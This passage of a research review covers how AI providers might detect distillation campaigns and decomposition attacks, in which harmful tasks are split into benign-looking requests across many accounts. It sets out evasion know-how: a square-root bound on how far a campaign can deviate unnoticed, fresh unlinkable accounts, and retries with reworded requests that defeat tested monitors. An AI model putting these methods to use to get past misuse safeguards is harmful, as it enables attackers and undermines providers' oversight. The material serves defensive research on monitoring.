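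This result may not hold for more capable attackers. The gains from undetected campaigns were 4 to 18 problems out of 400, and Khilar measured them with one small model, one test and two training runs. The undetected campaigns did badly because they had too few messages that were both useful and typical of real users. A small model wrote the prompts for the best undetected campaign, and a stronger model might write many more that escape detection.

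Real campaigns range from nearly ordinary traffic to traffic that is very easy to recognise. Khilar cites a campaign, reported by Anthropic in September 2026, that forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers in ten days through 5,380 accounts, each sending about six requests a day. If each account's traffic looked just like that of the customers behind it, no monitor that only read requests could tell it from ordinary use. Khilar did not simulate this case. Another campaign in the same report sent more than 151 million exchanges over three months, and Anthropic connected its accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt.

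### Finding a small group among many accounts

In Khilar's tests, the campaign controlled at least 14% of the accounts. On a service with 100,000 accounts, a campaign with 50 accounts would control 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the campaign's share to 2.5% or less, no detector had both a reliable threshold and a useful detection rate.

Evidence of the campaign remained in at least some of these tests, but the detector failed to pick out the campaign's accounts from the others. With an ideal threshold, which a company could not set in practice, the concentration detector's success fell from 100% to zero as the campaign's share fell from 20% to 0.5%. Yet when Khilar told the detector which accounts belonged to the campaign, their combined score exceeded the threshold at every campaign size.

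A third detector, which checked up to 20 candidate groups, found 93% to 100% of dataset campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts. But it also needed ideal thresholds, and the best practical ones gave a false-alarm rate of 5%. Knowing some of the accounts that belong together helped a lot. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method could recover 96% to 100% of the campaign's full set of accounts, again with ideal thresholds and with the campaign's size known.

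The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and other researchers have yet to confirm its results. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments, though nobody outside the project recorded when. Of these, 75 came true, 30 came partly true, 74 failed and Khilar could not test the other five. Publishing the failures makes the work easier to trust, but some of them concerned central ideas. Khilar designed the concentration detector to recognise machine-generated training data, but in the development weeks it caught that data 79% of the time and human-written maths problems 94% of the time. The detector picks out groups that share an unusual subject, whatever their purpose.

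### The square-root law

Khilar also calculates how far a campaign can depart from ordinary traffic before an ideal monitor could detect it. Suppose a share p of ordinary requests would be useful to the campaign, and the campaign wants a larger share c. The hardest such campaign to detect has the same mix of useful requests as ordinary traffic, and the same mix of other requests. Only the balance between the two kinds changes. Each request then provides this much evidence on average, measured as relative entropy:

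d = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)).

No campaign with the same share of useful requests can give a monitor less evidence. The monitor could look only at whether each request is useful, and by the data-processing inequality, discarding the other information cannot add evidence.

When c is only slightly larger than p, d is approximately (c − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Over n independent requests, the campaign obtains m = n(c − p) useful requests beyond the ordinary share. The total evidence is n times d, or

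m² ÷ (2p(1 − p)n).

As in Wald's test, a monitor with a false-positive rate of α needs about ln(1/α) nats to raise an alarm. Setting the total equal to this and solving for m gives

m ≈ √(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α)).

Twelve weeks at 1,640 requests a week make 19,680 requests. Khilar found that 1.48% of ordinary WildChat messages were useful for the maths campaign. With α at 1%, the formula gives

m ≈ √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605) ≈ 51.

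At the ordinary share, the same number of requests would include about 291 useful ones, so the campaign could have about 342 in total. With four times as many requests, the ordinary share would yield about 1,165 useful ones, but the extra allowance would only double, to about 103. As a campaign makes more requests over time, its share of useful ones therefore has to move closer to the ordinary share for it to stay hidden.

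The figure of 51 is not a sharp boundary. Catching half of campaigns at the same false-positive rate requires only about 1.6 nats, or about 30 extra requests. With fewer, even an ideal monitor would miss more than half.

Actual monitors perform far worse than an ideal one, which is given the accounts to watch and an exact model of how ordinary users behave. In the campaign of real messages in the table, half the messages were about maths. By the formula for d, each message provided about 1.4 nats, so an ideal monitor would need about four messages to reach 4.6 nats. Khilar's direction detector had about 1,640 messages a week and caught the campaign 4% of the time. This is partly because real users' requests are not independent, and someone with maths homework also sends many maths questions in a row, and partly because the detector had to find the accounts first.

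### Harmful aims that need only a few answers

The square-root law offers little protection against someone who needs only a few answers. Sun and colleagues' 91 tasks require 365 pieces in total, about four each. Four extra requests are well below the 51 in Khilar's example, and the ordinary share alone would provide many more than four. For a common subject, a long record of mostly ordinary requests could therefore contain everything a short task needs without differing measurably from normal traffic.

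If the record contains only the four useful requests, c is 1 and each request provides ln(1/0.0148), or 4.2 nats. Together they would provide about 17 nats, more than enough for an alarm. But this calculation again treats ordinary users' questions as independent. For an aim that takes only a few requests, the share of requests on the subject is a poor substitute for a count of the legitimate users who ask for the whole set.

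Attackers who need only a few answers may also lose nothing by looking ordinary. Khilar's campaigns lost much of their value because they needed thousands of useful answers and had to give up many of them to look ordinary. When Khilar instead trained a model that already had most of the skill, 100 maths answers raised its score by 9.8 points, and 900 raised it no further. Mixing in ordinary messages made no clear difference. A person who needs A, B and C is in a similar position, because three answers are enough and each is just as useful when the question is worded like a student's.

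Short requests also leave less room for attackers and legitimate users to differ. Garland argues that students' work is harder to distinguish from machine-written work when the assignment is tightly specified, such as a 500-word summary of an article, than when it is an open-ended essay. Garland doesn't measure the effect, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to a one-line question with an obvious wording.

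Waiting for more evidence does not help much either. Khilar considers a test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, which means it needs 4.6 nats of evidence to raise an alarm. With 320 past tests for comparison, one week can add at most 2.24 nats, however blatant the campaign is, so an alarm takes at least three weeks. Someone with four questions would usually have finished by then. The main tests also excluded accounts that sent fewer than ten messages in a week, so the data would not have included a person who opened an account, asked four questions and left.

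An attacker who asks a rare set of questions has few ordinary users to resemble. A company could learn which sets are rare by counting them in its own logs, but it would have to repeat the count because ordinary behaviour changes. In Khilar's development weeks, the strongest common pattern among accounts was 1.14 times as strong as it would have been if the accounts' messages were shuffled at random. In the 17 later weeks from the same public collection, that ratio was 2.22.

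## What happens when requests cannot be traced to one person?

Counting the people who ask every question in a set doesn't work if an attacker sends A, B and C from three accounts that the company can't connect. In their August 2026 study, Sun and colleagues calculate the best any defence could do against such an attacker, then test how close ten policies come to it.

### An ideal defender

The defender assumed in the calculation knows more than any real company. It remembers every request and has unlimited computing power. It knows which piece of which harmful task each answer would supply, and which requests belong to the same linkable group. But it must answer or refuse each request on arrival, without knowing what requests will come later or who will pool the answers.

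The groups into which a monitor can link requests don't always match the people who share answers. A monitor that keeps a separate record for each group will miss an attacker who controls three of them. The opposite error can occur when, for example, forty students who don't share answers use the same university account, because a monitor that treats the account as one person may mistake their homework for parts of a harmful plan.

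Any limit on the ideal defender also applies to every real monitor that uses the same records, because the ideal defender could run that monitor and ignore its other information. A better language model can't overcome the limit, and neither can an activation probe, since activations add no information to the records.

### The cost of stopping a single attempt

Suppose the attacker gets one try at each question, and three students ask for A, five ask for B and ten ask for C. The attacker's request for A is one of four. If nothing in the records helps the defender guess which one it is, a condition Sun and colleagues call role exchangeability, the defender will on average refuse each student's request for A as often as the attacker's.

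A defender that refuses the attacker's request for A 10% of the time will also refuse an average of 0.3 student requests. Achieving the same protection would mean refusing an average of 0.5 student requests for B or one for C. Losing any one piece ruins the attack, so the defender can refuse the fewest students by concentrating on A. Stopping the attack every time would then mean refusing three student requests. Spreading the refusals over all three questions doesn't help, because the chance of blocking at least one piece can't exceed the sum of the chances of blocking each.

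With many harmful tasks, the defender has to pay this minimum for every task. Let D be the sum of the minimums. Then

lowest attack success = 1 − (expected refusals of matched requests ÷ D),

or zero if the expected refusals exceed D. Attack success here means the success rate on whichever task the defender protects least well.

A defender can reach this limit by tossing one weighted coin for the whole period. On heads, the defender refuses everyone who asks for the piece of each task whose refusal burdens legitimate users least. On tails, the defender refuses nobody. Tossing a separate coin for each task would protect any single task equally well, but it would give many chances to an attacker who needs only one success. No company would want to run its service this way, but no other policy does better under these assumptions.

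Sun and colleagues apply the formula to their 91 tasks, which have 365 pieces in total. If one legitimate user asks for each piece, D is 91, because blocking the cheapest piece of each task costs one refusal. Stopping every attack then means refusing 91 of the 365 matched requests, or 24.9%. A defender that will refuse only 1% of them can afford 3.65 refusals on average, which leaves attack success at

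1 − 3.65/91 ≈ 96%.

These percentages don't depend on how many people use the service. If a hundred legitimate users asked for each piece, D and the number of matched requests would both be a hundred times larger. Uneven demand matters because the defender can choose the less popular pieces. In the experimental data, each piece has between 10 and 53 matched requests, which lowers the percentage needed to stop every attack to 17.5%. With a 1% limit, about 94% of attacks still succeed.

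A defender that cares about the average task instead of the worst can protect the tasks that take the fewest refusals to protect and leave the others unprotected. It can protect a quarter of the tasks by refusing 2.2% of matched requests.

The number of people a defender must turn away depends only on the least popular piece of each task. If a task needs pieces A, B and C, and a thousand students ask for A, a thousand for B and two for C, the defender can stop the attack by refusing C, which turns away two students.

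### Regular users and newcomers

The company can stop an attacker while refusing far fewer legitimate requests if it can recognise its legitimate users. Suppose a few firms send all the matched requests for A from accounts they have used for years, while the attacker always uses a new account. The company can refuse the first request for A from any account it hasn't seen before. This rule stops the attacker and refuses only one request from each firm.

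But if every student who asks for A also has a new account, refusing new accounts means refusing everyone who asks for A. The defender can't use account age to identify the attacker, so the earlier formula applies again.

Sun and colleagues arranged the same 11,393 matched requests in two ways. When all the requests for each piece came from one stable group, the defender could stop every attack by refusing one first request for each of the 91 tasks, or 0.8% of matched requests. When every request came from a new group, the defender had to refuse 17.5% to stop every attack. If the defender can refuse at most 1% of matched requests, attack success is therefore zero in the first arrangement and about 94% in the second.

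Across 800 random assignments of requests to groups, refusing newcomers under the 1% limit left a median attack success of 80%, with nine in ten results between 36% and 91%. None of these arrangements is an estimate of how real customers behave. Refusing newcomers also fails against an attacker who already has an established account.

### More than one attempt

People, including attackers, often try again when their requests fail. Suppose everyone may make up to R attempts. To keep a piece from the attacker, the defender now has to refuse all R attempts, and because it can't distinguish the attacker from the students, it has to refuse all of the students' attempts too.

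Let d be D divided by the number of matched requests when everyone asks once, which is 91/365, or 0.249, in the simple example. If the defender stops a share x of attacks, a share dx of students never get an answer. Each of those students sends R requests and the others send one. For every student there are therefore 1 + (R − 1)dx requests on average, and the defender refuses Rdx of them. The refused share is

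q = Rdx ÷ [1 + (R − 1)dx].

Solving for x gives

lowest attack success = 1 − x = 1 − q ÷ (d × [R − (R − 1)q]).

With one attempt and q at 1%, this gives 96% again. With five attempts, it gives

1 − 0.01 ÷ (0.249 × 4.96) ≈ 99.2%.

Retrying also lets attacks succeed in the favourable case, where legitimate users come from stable groups. Under the same 1% limit, no attack succeeds with one attempt, but 37% succeed with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

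Part of this deterioration comes from how the formula counts refusals. A student who is refused five times uses up five times as much of the 1% as a student who gives up after one refusal. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts each student once, and only if every attempt fails, so the number of attempts drops out of the formula. In the simple example, leaving 1% of students without an answer allows 96% of attacks to succeed, whether people get one attempt or five. An ideal defender therefore doesn't have to deny more students an answer when people retry, although it must issue more refusals.

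Policies that refuse inconsistently are more vulnerable because each retry is another chance to get through, as with random refusals. Attack success approaches 100% with more attempts, unless the policy always refuses at least one piece the attacker needs. If attackers and students are exchangeable, a policy that always refuses that piece to attackers must also always refuse it to students.

Attackers can also learn from which requests the company allows. In simulations, attackers who saw only whether each request succeeded raised their median success from 47% to 99%. The company learns much less from the same decisions, because it can't tell whether a refusal stopped an attacker or a student.

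### The experiment with 91 tasks

The 91 tasks come from the 262 synthetic programming tasks that remained after the splitting procedure described at the start of the report. Each task needs two to six working pieces of code, each with automatic tests. Sun and colleagues sent the attacker's requests one at a time to a commercial DeepSeek model. Of 2,149 requests, 1,845 produced code that passed its tests.

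They then used language models to rewrite the attacker's requests for harmless settings, varying the language, organisation and tone. A rewritten request counted as matched only if a new answer to it passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. About 59% of the new answers passed. This standard is strict because it establishes that the attacker and the harmless user would get the same working function, while many benchmarks only check that the questions look alike. They kept the tasks that had at least ten matched requests for every piece.

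To hide the attacker, they picked one of the requests that supplied a given piece and labelled it as the attacker's. They repeated this 64 times so that each request got this label about equally often. The wording, order and accounts stayed the same, and only the destination of the answer changed.

They set each policy's threshold using separate calibration tasks, with the aim of refusing at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The main test used 21 tasks resembling those in the training data. A harder test used 23 tasks from 11 families that had played no part in training or calibration. With one attempt per piece, the results were:

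| Policy | Attack success, main test | Matched requests refused | Attack success, unseen families | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Filter based on words and short phrases | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, an off-the-shelf filter | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
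| Language model with a running summary of past requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Language model with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Language model with a list of capabilities requested so far | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Comparison with known pieces of harmful tasks | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact knowledge of every piece, with one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

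All ten stayed within the limit for unrelated requests. Of those that also stayed within the limit for matched requests, the best stopped 2.4% of attacks in the main test and 1% on the unseen families.

The running summary stopped nearly all attacks on the unseen families, but only by refusing almost two thirds of matched requests. Its threshold, which had suited the calibration tasks, was far too strict for the new ones. To test whether better thresholds would solve the problem, Sun and colleagues chose new ones after seeing the results. Even so, the attack success rate under the best policy was 96.3% when it was allowed to refuse 1% of matched requests, and 60.3% when it was allowed to refuse 10%.

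The policy in the last row of the table was told which piece of a task each request was for, so it didn't have to interpret any text. It refused any request that would complete a task, even if the earlier pieces had gone to different people. This stopped every attack but also turned away many legitimate users. When the policy kept a separate record for each linkable group, it refused no matched requests and stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new identity for every piece. A defender that also knew who was pooling the answers would have stopped every attack without refusing anyone else.

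Even this policy refused more matched requests than necessary, because it had to decide on each request before later ones arrived. It refused 22.4%, while a defender with hindsight could have stopped every attack by refusing 17.1% of the same requests.

Demand for the pieces affected the actual policies more than the ideal one. In further tests on the unseen families, at the highest ratio of 11.6 matched requests per attack request, attack success was at least 99.4% on the first attempt and 100% by the second for every policy within the limits. With one matched request per attack request, the running summary limited attack success to 40% on the first attempt and 84% by the fifth.

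The experiment could show when a defence worked. In one version, the attacks contained a fixed signal that two simple policies could learn. One policy cut the attacks' first-attempt success rate to 9% and the other cut it to zero, but one retry with a reworded request raised both rates to about 99%.

The poor results of some policies are weaker evidence than they look. The four that relied on a language model used a small one (2 billion parameters) and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched requests began with a long background passage, so in 2,488 of 2,491 cases the excerpt ended before the question. TwinGate processed less than 5% of a typical request. When Sun and colleagues gave it the full text without the background passage, it recognised pieces of harmful tasks better, but they still found no usable threshold.

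A strong current model that read every request in full would probably do better than these policies. But under a 1% limit, attacks on the least protected task succeed about 94% of the time even against the ideal defender, so the benefit of better reading is limited. The policy with exact knowledge is more informative than the others because reading errors can't explain its refusals.

### Are attackers really indistinguishable?

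The researchers decided which request belonged to the attacker, so the policies' failure to pick it out is unsurprising. A critic could say the researchers built the conclusion into the data.

Sun and colleagues reply that a fragment is harmful because of where its answer goes, and that an attacker can choose any wording a legitimate user might choose. Without the rotation, a policy could also have succeeded by recognising how the researchers had written the matched requests. To check whether authorship would reveal an attacker, they collected 347 requests written by the attacker's own language model. Three filters rated these less suspicious than requests from the model that had written most of the matched set. The researchers acknowledge that this check covers only one possible clue. It doesn't establish that the timing, the accounts and the rest of the history match.

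The limit weakens gradually if there are other clues. Suppose a defender can refuse an attacker's request k times as often as a matched request for the same piece. Each degree of protection then costs only 1/k as many refusals, and the proof gives

attack success ≥ 1 − k × (expected refusals of matched requests ÷ D).

In the simple example with a 1% limit, the minimum is 96% when k is 1, 80% when k is 5, and 60% when k is 10. When k reaches 25, the formula no longer rules out stopping every attack. Only a strong clue could therefore make much difference to the defender.

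In the main test, only one policy that refused any matched requests met both limits. It refused attack requests 1.015 times as often as matched ones. This ratio is weak evidence about k for real attackers, because the researchers assigned the roles evenly.

TwinGate's earlier success on traffic with no account information shows how much clues such as subject matter can matter. Sun and colleagues had used the same language models to split both harmless and harmful tasks so that writing style wouldn't distinguish them, but subject matter still could.

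### Are new identities free?

The model allows attackers to use as many unlinkable identities as they like. Some evidence suggests that well-funded groups can get new accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access through resellers that replaced any banned account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

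Although the accounts were easy to replace, Anthropic linked them through IP addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Other companies had seen some of the same groups on their own services. Anthropic traced at least one campaign to individual researchers.

These campaigns averaged almost 700 exchanges per account, which gave Anthropic far more to compare than if someone had asked four questions from four accounts. Linking the reseller's accounts also wouldn't show who asked for what, because the group would include unrelated customers, as with the shared university account.

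The six people who attacked Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor could also create new identities freely. They used 1,159 user IDs in 2,985 sessions, but they often reused attacks, which left traces that the monitor could use. An attacker whose first questions worked would leave fewer such traces.

Blocking an account also achieves little when new accounts are free. In the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, the company refuses all of a user's requests after a flag, but this barely hinders an attacker who can open a new account a minute later.

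### Do the tasks resemble real ones?

The formula assumes that no two tasks share pieces. But one function might be useful for several harmful tasks, and refusing it would disrupt all of them. Sun and colleagues tested this by merging pieces from different tasks. When 80% of pieces were shared, the proportion of matched requests that had to be refused to stop every attack fell from 17.5% to 13.4%. Assuming separate pieces may therefore overstate how many requests a defender must refuse, but even with this overlap the proportion was not close to 1%.

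The assumption about demand could matter much more. Every piece of every task in the main data has at least ten matched requests, but language models wrote those requests, and their number depends on how many of the rewritten versions worked, not on whether anyone would ask for those functions in ordinary life. If most harmful tasks include one piece that almost nobody else wants, a company could stop those tasks with very little effect on legitimate users.

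This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that the 17.5% would carry over to real services. The attacker has some freedom to respond by splitting the task differently, so that every piece is something people commonly want. Sun and colleagues used one plan per task and didn't look for the plan with the most popular pieces, so an attacker's best plan could be harder to stop than theirs.

The tasks are also all about programming, and the unseen ones come from only 11 families. Code suits such an experiment because a computer can check whether each piece works and whether the pieces fit together. No similar test can show that four answers about biology would let someone carry out a laboratory procedure. The researchers used a commercial service as it existed on July 30, 2026, and warn against applying the figures to other models or subjects without new measurements.

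A company might also reject the 1% limit on matched requests because these requests may be a tiny share of its traffic. In one test, they made up 0.061% of harmless traffic, so refusing 25.5% of them would mean refusing 0.016% of all harmless requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the people turned away need those functions for.

### How a company could find out

Public collections of conversations don't show who pools answers or which accounts belong to the same person. An AI company could learn more from its own records by counting how many accounts ask for each piece of a given harmful task in a month. Refusing the piece with the lowest count would stop the attack while affecting the fewest accounts. That decision is easy if only two accounts asked for the piece, but a refusal would be very hard to defend if 20,000 did.

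The company could also check how many of those accounts are new. If established customers send 99% of the requests for some piece, refusing newcomers would affect about 1% of requests. If most requests come from people who signed up that week, accounts would provide almost no help. Shared computers and changed email addresses would make some regular users look new, so the company would need to test how reliably it recognises them.

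The company could measure how many identities it fails to link by paying testers to complete harmless tasks from as many separate accounts as they can get. Because it would know which accounts belonged to each tester, it could count the links its systems missed. It could also record how much money and time each new identity took. The count would depend on how hard the testers tried, so it would be safer to treat it as a minimum for what a determined attacker could do.

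None of this shows how real attackers differ from legitimate users who ask for the same things. To learn that, the company needs cases in which someone has independently established who combined the answers. Brown and colleagues describe one possible source. After a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, reports described what he had asked ChatGPT, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A company with the full list of questions from such a case could count how many other users had asked the same ones and check whether anything about the accounts or the timing would have set the attacker apart.

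Attackers who get caught are a biased sample, but if even they look like ordinary users, the assumption that attackers are indistinguishable from ordinary users becomes much more credible.
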